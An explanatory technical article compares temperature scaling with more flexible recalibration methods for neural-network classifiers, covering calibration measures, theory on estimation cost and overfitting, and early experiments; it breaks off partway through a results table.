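# Temperature scaling against more complex recalibration models, and whether they overfit the held-out set

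## What recalibration does and how it is judged

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes, and most classifiers also give each class a probability. These probabilities are often systematically wrong. Modern neural networks, for example, tend to give their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy warrants. Recalibration corrects the probabilities after training without changing the classifier. An engineer fits a small second model, the calibrator, which maps the classifier's outputs to better probabilities. The calibrator is fitted on the calibration set, usually a few thousand labelled examples not used in training.

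Researchers disagree about how many parameters a calibrator should have. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that temperature scaling, which has one parameter, matched or beat the other methods on most tasks. They concluded that a calibrator with tens of thousands of parameters "will overfit to a small validation set, even when applying regularization". Overfitting means fitting chance features of the validation set, which makes predictions on new data worse. Regularisation is a penalty that pulls the fitted parameters towards a simple default. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) agreed that some overfitting happens, but their calibrators, some with 10,100 parameters, beat temperature scaling in many cases when fitted with a suitable penalty.

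### Three strengths of calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Calibration can be defined at three strengths. Top-class calibration concerns only the class that the classifier ranks first. If it labels 100 photographs with confidence 0.8, about 80 of the labels should be right. Class-wise calibration applies to every class, whatever its rank. Of all the photographs given a 0.1 probability of showing a cat, a tenth should show cats. Full calibration considers all the class probabilities together. Of the photographs given exactly cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and fox 0.1, 70% should be cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes.

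Full calibration implies top-class and class-wise calibration, but a classifier can have both of these without being fully calibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three classes. The classifier predicts each of the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 equally often. When it predicts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true rates are (0, 0.7, 0.3), and when it predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Neither prediction matches the true rates, so the classifier is not fully calibrated. But the second class's true rates, 0.7 and 0.5, average to the predicted 0.6, and the other errors cancel in the same way, so the classifier passes the top-class and class-wise tests.

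The difference between top-class and full calibration can matter in use. The same authors imagine a car whose classifier gives "no creature" a probability of 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 entirely on either a person or an animal. A top-class check treats these two reports as identical, though a sensible driver would respond to them differently. Much of the literature nevertheless uses top-class calibration, which Guo and colleagues called "perfect calibration". Full calibration is also very hard to check directly, because with many classes hardly any two examples receive the same list of probabilities.

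### The standard calibrators

Before it produces probabilities, a neural network produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_K}}$$

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one fitted number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. For three classes with logits (4, 2, 1), the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At $T = 2$ the logits become (2, 1, 0.5) and the probabilities about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The first class is still the most probable, because dividing by a positive number keeps the order of the logits, so temperature scaling cannot change a classifier's accuracy. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, which approach $1/K$ each for $K$ classes as $T$ grows. Temperatures below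 1 sharpen them, and the top class's probability approaches 1 as $T$ approaches 0. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the method does not need the logits, since raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling to a sum of one gives the same answer.

Temperature scaling descends from Platt scaling, a 1999 method for problems with two classes and one score $z$. Platt scaling computes $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues extended it to many classes in two further ways. Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling computes each corrected logit from all the original ones, using a $K \times K$ matrix of weights $W$ and offsets $b$.

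| Calibrator | Corrected probabilities | Parameters | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(az + b)$ | 2 (two classes only) | – | – | – |
| Temperature scaling | softmax of $z/T$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | softmax of $v_k z_k + b_k$ | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | softmax of $Wz + b$ | K(K+1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Temperature scaling is a special case of vector scaling, with every multiplier equal to $1/T$ and every offset zero. Vector scaling is in turn a special case of matrix scaling, with zeros off the diagonal of $W$. A richer calibrator fitted without a penalty therefore always matches or beats a simpler one on the calibration set, so the dispute is entirely about new data. Vector and matrix scaling can also change the predicted class. For example, an offset of 3 on the second class turns the logits (4, 2, 1)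 into (4, 5, 1), which makes the second class the prediction, with a probability of about 0.72. Such a change may correct one of the classifier's mistakes or add a new one.

Two older methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression, assume no formula for the correction. For a yes/no problem, histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the observed share of positive examples there. If 30 of the 50 calibration examples with probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 are positive, every future output in that range becomes 0.6. Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data by fitting the nondecreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the labels. For more than two classes, both methods usually work one-versus-rest, fitting a separate yes/no calibrator for each class and rescaling the results to sum to one. Kull and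 colleagues note that the rescaled probabilities need not be calibrated even if each separate calibrator is, and the class with the highest probability can also change.

### How engineers fit a calibrator

The calibration set has to be separate from the training set because a classifier does better on its training examples than on new ones. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, explains that a calibrator fitted to the training examples would give new examples probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

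The standard way to fit temperature, vector and matrix scaling is to choose the parameters that minimise log loss on the calibration set. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class, averaged over examples. It is a proper score, meaning that its average is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For temperature scaling, log loss is convex in $1/T$, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one.

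Mattei and Loureiro interpret the fitted temperature as the one at which the average log loss on the calibration set equals the average expected if the corrected probabilities were right. Suppose that photographs with logits (4, 2, 1) belong to the three classes at rates of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If the uncorrected probabilities were right, the average log loss would be 0.52, but it is actually 1.05. At $T = 2$, the expected and actual averages are both 0.91.

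If the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, log loss keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero, and the fit makes the classifier completely certain of every prediction. This can happen by luck on a small calibration set, so even a one-parameter calibrator can overfit. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a slight penalty.

Training usually minimises log loss too, but the classifier can still need correcting, partly because the network itself overfits. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Over a stretch of training, log loss on new images got worse while the error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%. Mattei and Loureiro caution that theoretical results on logistic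 regression suggest a more complicated explanation.

A second cause of miscalibration is a model that is too limited to fit the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally common classes on a line, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve, so its probabilities are badly calibrated however much data it has.

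### ECE, log loss and the Brier score

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

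Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number of test examples. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 400 have average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.55, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. This form of ECE measures only top-class calibration. Kull and colleagues proposed a class-wise version that computes these gaps for every class and averages them.

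Proper scores work without bins. Besides log loss the usual one is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the running example, if the first class turns out to be true, the uncorrected probabilities score 0.04 and those at $T = 2$ score 0.21, so the overconfident forecast looks better. If the second class is true, the scores are 1.50 and 1.01, and the overconfident forecast pays for it. Averaged over the true rates assumed above, it does worse, 0.60 against 0.53. The two scores differ in how they punish extremes: log loss is infinite when the true class received a probability of zero, while the Brier score never exceeds 2.

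### Calibration error and refinement error

A proper score responds to two different qualities of a classifier, and mathematicians can separate them exactly. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), Jochen Bröcker extended the separation from the Brier score to every strictly proper score, that is, every score for which the true probabilities are the only best answer. Write $f(X)$ for the classifier's output on an input $X$, and $C$ for the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive that same output. Then

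$$\text{expected score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,d(f(X), C)\,]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,e(C)\,]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance and $e(C)$ is $\sum_k C_k(1 - C_k)$, the score that remains even when the forecast is $C$ itself. In the running example, the average score of 0.60 is the sum of 0.07 calibration error and 0.53 refinement error, and $T = 2$ removes the calibration error. For log loss, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and $e$ is the entropy. Refinement error reflects how poorly the outputs separate the classes. It is zero if the output determines the true class and largest if the output carries no information about it.

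No calibrator can lower refinement error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved that refinement error equals the lowest expected score that any remapping of the classifier's outputs can achieve. Applying a calibrator and then the best further remapping is itself a remapping of the original outputs, so it cannot achieve a lower score than that minimum. For example, two photographs with the same output get the same corrected output, and no function of the output alone can tell them apart.

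A calibrator can raise refinement error by merging outputs that used to be distinct. Histogram binning merges outputs whenever two different probabilities fall into the same bin. Temperature scaling never merges them, because the original probabilities can always be recovered from the scaled ones.

When a proper score falls after recalibration, calibration error must therefore have fallen by at least as much, because the other term can only stay the same or rise. This holds for expected scores, so a small fall on a finite test set may still be due to chance. It also holds only when the same frozen classifier is used before and after. As scikit-learn's guide warns, the worse calibrated of two different classifiers may have the lower Brier score if it separates the classes much better. Błasiok and colleagues show that a two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping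 of its outputs lowers its strictly proper score.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who ignores the input and always states the overall class frequencies is calibrated but useless, as both Kull and colleagues and, more recently, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) point out. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) give a numerical example in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*. Half of all cases have a 0.9 chance of a positive outcome, the other half have a 0.1 chance, and the forecast is always 0.5. Half the cases are positive overall, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score, in the two-class form $(p - y)^2$, is 0.25. Of this, 0.09 comes from randomness that no forecaster could remove, and the remaining 0.16 comes from giving both groups the same forecast. A forecaster who gave each group its true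 probability would score 0.09.

According to *CalArena*, a benchmark of recalibration methods (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the easiest way to recalibrate any classifier is to replace every output with the class frequencies in the calibration set. This constant forecast would have an ECE close to zero on new data, but it would discard everything the classifier had learned about individual inputs. *CalArena* therefore judges a calibrator by how much it lowers a proper score, which reflects both the gain in calibration and any loss of refinement.

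### Too simple or too flexible

A calibrator can fail because it cannot express the correction the classifier needs. Suppose a classifier's logit for "dog" is always 1 too high and the others are right. Vector scaling can correct this by using one of its offsets to subtract 1 from that logit. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every class, so even the best temperature leaves "dog" overrated, and more calibration data would not help.

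A flexible calibrator fails by fitting noise in the calibration data. In histogram binning, if a bin has a true rate of 0.8 and holds 20 calibration examples, its observed rate will typically be off by about 0.09 by chance, and the calibrator applies that error to every future prediction in the bin. With 500 examples, the typical error is below 0.02. For the same reason, isotonic regression can be expected to match or beat Platt scaling only above roughly 1,000 examples, according to scikit-learn's guide. Matrix scaling needs much more data. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-100 and fitted 10,100 parameters, about two per image.

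Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, compare the choice of model complexity to the bias–variance trade-off in regression. They say the right complexity depends on the size of the calibration set and the nature of the miscalibration. The usual warning against matrix scaling also depends on the size of the calibration set. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) repeats that warning nine years after the method appeared, but only for calibration sets that are small relative to the number of classes.

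## What theory says about the right correction and the cost of learning it

Statisticians can calculate how far a simple calibrator falls short of the right correction and how much error a flexible one adds by fitting noise, but only for cases much simpler than a real network.

### The ideal correction for two classes

A two-class classifier produces a single logit $z$ and gives the positive class a probability of $\sigma(z)$. The logit is therefore the classifier's log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the positive class's probability divided by the negative class's. The ideal correction replaces $z$ with the true log-odds among all inputs that receive the logit $z$. By Bayes' theorem these are

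$$\log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-} + \log\frac{\text{density of } z \text{ among positives}}{\text{density of } z \text{ among negatives}}$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of positives and negatives.

In their paper on structured matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues worked this out for about the simplest classifier there is. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, and the classifier is a logistic regression, so its logit is a weighted sum of the input's features. A weighted sum of such features is normal too. The logits of the positives therefore follow a normal distribution with some mean $m_+$ and variance $s_+^2$, and those of the negatives follow another with mean $m_-$ and variance $s_-^2$. The logarithm of a normal density is $-(z-m)^2/(2s^2) - \log s$ plus a constant. Subtracting one such expression from the other leaves true log-odds of $az^2 + bz + c$, with

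$$a = \frac{1}{2s_-^2} - \frac{1}{2s_+^2}, \qquad b = \frac{m_+}{s_+^2} - \frac{m_-}{s_-^2}, \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_+ s_-}{\pi_- s_+} + \frac{m_-^2}{2s_-^2} - \frac{m_+^2}{2s_+^2}$$

If the negatives have mean −1 and variance 1, the positives have mean 1 and variance 4, and there are equal numbers of each, the formulas give $a = 0.375$, $b = 1.25$ and $c = -0.318$.

| Logit | Classifier's probability of positive | True probability of positive |
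|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

At a logit of −4 the true log-odds are 6 − 5 − 0.318 = 0.682, so an input that the classifier scores as almost certainly negative is more likely positive than not. This happens because the positives are so spread out that they outnumber the negatives that far to the left. No temperature can correct this, because $\sigma(-4/T)$ is below one half for every positive $T$. Platt scaling can't either, unless its multiplier is negative, which would ruin the predictions at other logits.

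Only about one input in 260 has a logit of −4 or lower, but mistakes on these inputs have a large log loss. By numerical integration, the uncorrected classifier has an average log loss of 0.525. The best temperature, about 1.2, lowers it to 0.521, while the ideal correction lowers it to 0.469, so temperature scaling achieves very little of the possible improvement. The ideal correction also changes some predictions, to positive for logits below −3.57 and to negative for logits between 0 and 0.24, which raises accuracy from 76.6% to 77.3%.

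The quadratic term vanishes only if the two variances are equal, and the ideal correction is then a multiplier and an offset, as in Platt scaling. Temperature scaling has no offset, so with equal variances it is ideal only if $\log(\pi_+/\pi_-) = (m_+^2 - m_-^2)/(2s^2)$, which makes the offset zero. If both variances in the example are 1 and there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, the true log-odds are $2z$, and a temperature of one half is exactly right. If only one input in ten is positive, the true log-odds are $2z - 2.2$. The true probability at a logit of 0 is then 0.10, but temperature scaling gives 0.50 at every temperature.

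Real logits are not normally distributed, so these formulas don't apply to them directly. Berta and colleagues instead fitted the three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ to calibration data, as one fits Platt scaling. Across 104 two-class tabular datasets and seven kinds of classifier, quadratic scaling lowered log loss by 0.018 on average, temperature scaling with a little smoothing by 0.017, Platt scaling by 0.015 and plain temperature scaling by 0.014. The differences between quadratic scaling and the other methods were small but statistically significant. With few calibration examples, quadratic, Platt and plain temperature scaling performed about equally, and quadratic scaling did better than the other two on larger sets.

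### More than two classes

The same reasoning works for $K$ classes. First subtract the average logit from all the logits, which does not affect the softmax. If the resulting vector $z$ is normal within each class, the ideal calibrator applies the softmax to the scores

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\, z^\top S_i^{+} z \;+\; m_i^\top S_i^{+} z \;+\; c_i$$

for each class $i$. Here $m_i$ is the mean of $z$ in class $i$, and $S_i$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each logit varies and how the logits vary together. The plus sign marks a generalised inverse, needed because the centred logits always sum to zero, and $c_i$ is a constant that depends on the class's frequency and spread.

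If all the classes have the same covariance matrix, the quadratic term is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, so matrix scaling suffices. If the covariances differ, the right model has $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters, or 1,110 for ten classes and about a million for a hundred. Berta and colleagues judged this too many to fit, so they did not test the quadratic model on problems with many classes.

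A small example shows why even the linear part can need a full matrix. Suppose a classifier's logits for cat, dog and fox average (4, 2, 0) on photographs of cats, (2, 4, 0) on dogs and (0, 0, 4) on foxes. Around these averages each logit varies independently with variance 4, and the three animals are equally common. Bayes' theorem gives the correct scores:

$$\text{cat: } z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 - 2.5, \qquad \text{dog: } \tfrac12 z_1 + z_2 - 2.5, \qquad \text{fox: } z_3 - 2$$

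A high dog logit is partial evidence for a cat, because cats raise it too. For a photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for fox, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while the true ones are 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004. Temperature scaling would need $T = 2$ to correct the odds of cat against dog and $T = 0.8$ to correct the odds of cat against fox, so no single temperature corrects both. Vector scaling also fails in general, because the true odds of cat against fox depend on the dog logit and vector scaling has no weight that connects them. If each animal raised only its own logit, by 4, the softmax probabilities would already be correct.

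Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

### Networks that memorise overlapping classes

In the examples so far, temperature scaling leaves part of the error uncorrected. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) describes cases where it can fail almost completely. In the simplest, each class occupies an interval of length 1 on a line. The classes come in pairs whose intervals overlap, and the pairs lie far apart. If cat and dog are one such pair, a point in their overlap is equally likely to be either. But a network that has memorised its training set is sure of "cat" near training points that happened to be labelled cat, and sure of "dog" near those labelled dog.

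Chidambaram and Ge make this precise with two assumptions. First, at each training point, the logit of the labelled class exceeds the others by more than $\log K$, and the other logits are roughly equal. Second, the labelled logit changes little close to enough of the training points. Temperature scaling then cannot raise the probability of "dog" alone, because raising $T$ takes probability from "cat" and spreads it evenly over all the other classes.

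With 100 classes and 99 equal logits, the best a temperature can do in the overlap is to give "cat" 0.5 and every other class, including "dog", about 0.005. The log loss is then $\tfrac12 \log 99 \approx 2.3$ higher than with the true probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the error grows at least in proportion to $\log K$ and to the amount of overlap, even if the engineer picks the temperature knowing the true probabilities.

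They propose training the network with Mixup instead, which uses blends of examples with correspondingly blended labels. They prove that for one version of Mixup, the error stays below a constant however many classes there are. They do not analyse matrix scaling, but it would fix the example above if the two intervals coincide completely. Suitable weights from the cat logit to the dog score and from the dog logit to the cat score would give each animal a probability of about half. The theorem is therefore an argument against using only one parameter, and what it implies for richer calibrators is open.

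The theorem also assumes that the remaining logits are equal. A network that has memorised a photograph of a cat may still give "dog" the second-highest logit, and to that extent temperature scaling can do better than the theorem implies.

The experiments in the same paper are less convincing than the proofs. Chidambaram and Ge trained a network on two heavily overlapping classes and reported log losses of 3.7 and 4.3 after temperature scaling. But a very high temperature gives both classes a probability of one half, for a log loss of 0.69 on any two-class problem, and a properly fitted temperature could hardly have done worse. The search for the temperature evidently stopped too early. This may be because they followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues, whose search Berta and colleagues later found did not always converge. That fault has since been fixed. Because the temperature was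 poorly fitted, the large advantage they report for Mixup is weak evidence about how well temperature scaling can work.

### A check on whether one temperature is enough

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose a single temperature $T$ so that the classifier's average confidence on the calibration set equals its accuracy, instead of minimising log loss. If some temperature made all the probabilities exactly right, both methods would find it given enough data. A gap between the two temperatures is therefore a sign that no single temperature can fully correct the probabilities.

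Clarté and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the temperature, minimizing log loss and matching confidence to accuracy. They simulated logistic regression in the limit where the number of training examples and the number of input features grow in proportion. When the true probabilities followed a logistic curve, the two rules gave nearly the same ECE, differing by about 0.01 percentage points. When the true probability instead jumped from 0 to one half and then to 1, with 20 training examples per feature, the two temperatures differed by about 30%, and matching confidence to accuracy gave the lower ECE. They conclude that fitting a temperature by log loss works best when a softmax generated the labels.

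On eight image classifiers, however, the two temperatures never differed by more than about 8%, and the Brier scores were almost identical. That is mildly reassuring for temperature scaling, but only for the top class, because confidence and accuracy do not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The error in the cat–dog–fox example is in that division.

### What each fitted parameter costs

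Suppose a calibrator can express the right correction but has to learn its parameters from $n$ examples. In the simplest case, an engineer estimates one parameter, the share $q$ of positives in a population, and uses the estimate as the forecast for everyone. If the estimate is off by $e$, the expected log loss rises by about $e^2/(2q(1-q))$. The average value of $e^2$ is $q(1-q)/n$, so the factors of $q(1-q)$ cancel and the average increase in log loss is about $1/(2n)$, whatever $q$ is.

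The same cancellation happens with any number of parameters. Near its lowest point the expected log loss is shaped like a bowl, steep in the directions to which the probabilities are most sensitive. But the data also say most about those directions, so the errors there are smallest. Write $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives that describes the bowl, and $e$ for the vector of errors in the $p$ fitted parameters. A miss of $e$ costs $\tfrac12 e^\top H e$. For large $n$ the errors have covariance matrix $H^{-1}/n$, so the average cost is

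$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\text{trace}(H H^{-1}) = \frac{p}{2n}$$

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019) set out the argument for this classical result in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, and note that in large samples no method can improve on it in general if the model is right. The cost also varies from one calibration set to the next. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) recall in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that $2n$ times the cost follows a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2p}$.

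To apply the formula, one has to count the parameters that make a difference. Adding the same row to every row of the weight matrix in matrix scaling raises all the scores equally and leaves the softmax unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every offset. This removes $K + 1$ of the $K(K+1)$ parameters and leaves $K^2 - 1$ free ones. Vector scaling has $2K - 1$. For a calibration set of 5,000 examples, the formula gives these costs in log loss:

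| Calibrator | Free parameters | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Vector scaling | 2K − 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Matrix scaling | K² − 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 (formula unreliable) |

For matrix scaling with ten classes the typical variation around 0.01 is only 0.0014, so the cost is quite predictable.

A richer calibrator improves on temperature scaling if the log loss it could save with perfectly known parameters, $\Delta$, is larger than the loss added by estimating its extra parameters. The break-even size of the calibration set is the number of extra parameters divided by $2\Delta$. In the two-class example, the quadratic correction has two extra parameters and saves about 0.05, so it should help from about 20 examples. That is too few to trust the formula, but the order of magnitude is clear. Matrix scaling with ten classes has 98 extra parameters,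 so it would need about 4,900 examples to break even if it could save 0.01, and about 24,500 if it could save only 0.002. With a hundred classes and a possible saving of 0.01, it would need about half a million.

So whether a calibrator is a good choice depends on $\Delta$, a property of the classifier and the data that has to be found by experiment.

Fitting noise in the calibration set raises the log loss on new data by about $p/(2n)$ and lowers it on the calibration set by about the same amount. The calibration-set loss therefore underestimates the loss on new data by about $p/n$, which is 0.02 for matrix scaling with ten classes and 5,000 examples. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, adds this amount back.

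The formula assumes that the calibrator can express the true correction. When it cannot, the loss added by learning the correction is still proportional to $1/n$, but Mourtada and Gaïffas show that an effective number of parameters replaces $p$. This number depends on the data and, for logistic regression, can be arbitrarily large. In the two-class example, where temperature scaling cannot express the true correction, the effective number is only about 1.3, compared with one actual parameter.

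### When the weights run off to infinity

With too many parameters, the fit may have no finite solution. Chardon and colleagues explain when this happens in two-class logistic regression, which includes Platt scaling. If some linear rule classifies every calibration example correctly, the log loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it. The fitted probabilities go to 0 and 1, and a single mistake on new data then has an infinite log loss. Because perfect separation always has some tiny chance of happening, the average excess log loss is strictly infinite for every $n$. The formula $p/(2n)$ describes the excess when the calibration examples are not perfectly separated.

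Temperature scaling has this problem only when the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, the chance of that is about 8% with 50 examples and negligible with 5,000. Matrix scaling has far more ways to separate the examples. In a CIFAR-100 calibration set of 5,000 images, any two of the hundred classes have about 100 images between them. With 100 logits per image, some linear rule can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Separating all the classes at once is harder, but the data still constrain the weights very little.

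In 1965, Thomas Cover showed that when labels are pure noise, perfect separation becomes unlikely above about two examples per feature. Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur later located this threshold for labels that depend on the features, again assuming normally distributed features and very large samples. Chardon and colleagues point out that a stronger dependence makes separation more likely, because the labels then rarely contradict the best linear rule. A flexible calibrator therefore needs more calibration data to keep its weights finite when the classifier is more accurate.

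Near the boundary the solution is finite but the weights are far too large, and $p/(2n)$ greatly underestimates the increase in log loss. It gives 1.0 for matrix scaling on CIFAR-100, where Berta and colleagues measured increases between 8 and 38.

### What a penalty changes

The excess losses above are for calibrators fitted without a penalty. To see how much a penalty can help, consider a single weight whose default is the value that plain temperature scaling would use. Let $r$ be the square of the ratio between the weight's true distance from its default and the typical error of an unpenalised estimate, so that $r$ is large when the difference is easy to detect from the calibration set. In units of $1/(2n)$, the excess loss is $r$ if the weight stays at its default, 1 if it is fitted freely, and $r/(1+r)$ if it is fitted with the best possible quadratic penalty.

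| True difference compared with typical error | Left at default | Fitted freely | Fitted with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (r = 1/9) | 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Equal (r = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Three times (r = 9) | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |

The best penalty beats both alternatives in every row, which weakens the general claim that matrix scaling overfits even when regularised. The improvement over temperature scaling can still be too small to notice. If the differences are small throughout, as in the top row, the 90 off-diagonal weights at $K = 10$ and $n = 5{,}000$ add 0.0010 to the expected loss if left at zero, 0.009 if fitted freely and 0.0009 with the best penalty.

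However, the best penalty strength depends on $r$, which is unknown and differs from weight to weight. In practice, an engineer uses one strength for a whole group of weights and has to guess it or estimate it from the same scarce data. A penalty that is much too weak brings back the estimation error of the unpenalized fit, and one that is much too strong leaves the weights at their defaults.

### Sample sizes for binning

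Histogram binning doesn't assume a formula for the correction, so it can't assume the wrong one, but it needs much more data than scaling methods. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares the two approaches on two-class problems, measuring calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between stated and true probabilities. To reduce this error to $\epsilon$, a scaling method needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, provided that some setting of its parameters has an error that low. Histogram binning with $B$ bins needs a number proportional to $B/\epsilon^2$, because it has to estimate each bin's rate separately.

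Kumar and colleagues propose a combination that needs only about $B + 1/\epsilon^2$, apart from constants and logarithms. For an error of 0.02 and 100 bins, that is 2,600 in place of 250,000. Their method splits the calibration set into three parts:

1. Fit a scaling function, such as Platt scaling, on one part.
2. Use another part to choose bins that each hold the same number of scaled outputs.
3. On the remaining part, average the scaled outputs in each bin and use that average for every future prediction in the bin.

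Histogram binning would average the labels in the last step. In the earlier 20-example bin, that gave a typical error of 0.09. The combined method averages the scaled outputs instead, and if those all lie between 0.78 and 0.82, their average is off by less than 0.005. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins per class, the combined method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

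However, the guarantee only limits the squared error to twice that of the best function in the chosen family, plus $\epsilon^2$. If the best Platt function has an error of 0.05, the guaranteed error never falls below 0.07, however much data there is. The proof also puts the number of parameters into an unspecified constant, and Kumar and colleagues list the dependence on that number as an open question. Their theorem therefore cannot show whether one parameter or ten thousand is better, which is the question in the dispute over matrix scaling.

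*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) analyses two sources of error in histogram binning used alone. With bins that hold equal numbers of examples, noise in the estimated rates adds a squared error of order $B/n$. Merging different outputs into one bin discards information and adds an error of order $1/B^2$. The total is smallest when $B$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$, and it then shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$. Eight times as much data cuts this error to a quarter, whereas it would cut the error of a correctly specified scaling method to an eighth. If no function in the scaling family is right, binning has the lower error given enough data, because its error goes to zero while some of the scaling method's error remains.

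Their simulation matched the predicted rates fairly closely. It used two classes with logits centred at −2 and 2 and variances of 1. The ideal correction for these logits is a temperature of one quarter, so the simulation tests the theory of binning in a case where temperature scaling would have been perfect.

The $n^{-2/3}$ rate depends on the true rate not changing too abruptly between neighbouring outputs and never falling as the output rises. Without the first condition, Sun and colleagues can bound the loss from merging only by a multiple of $1/B$, and the best rate the bound allows slows to about $n^{-1/2}$. The two-class example with unequal variances violates the second condition, since inputs with a logit of −4 are positive more often than inputs with a logit of −2. Sun and colleagues analyse only two classes and leave the extension to more classes for future work.

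## The first comparisons on neural networks, 2017 to 2019

The dispute over matrix scaling goes back to experiments from 2017. Guo and colleagues fitted six calibrators to each of 19 neural networks and measured top-class ECE, using 15 bins, on separate test examples.

Fifteen of the networks classified images. Ten of these used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, with 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. Two used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with 25,000 images for calibration. The other three classified 200 species of birds, 196 kinds of car and the digits of Street View House Numbers (SVHN), with calibration sets of 2,897, 4,020 and 6,000 images respectively. The four text classifiers had calibration sets of 872 to 2,259 documents. Most of the image networks were deep designs of the time, such as ResNets, but LeNet was a five-layer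 design from 1998.

Besides temperature, vector and matrix scaling, Guo and colleagues tried histogram binning, isotonic regression and Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), which averages over many ways of choosing the bins.

### Where matrix scaling failed

These are the top-class ECEs for a few of the networks:

| Network and data | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
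|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.58% |
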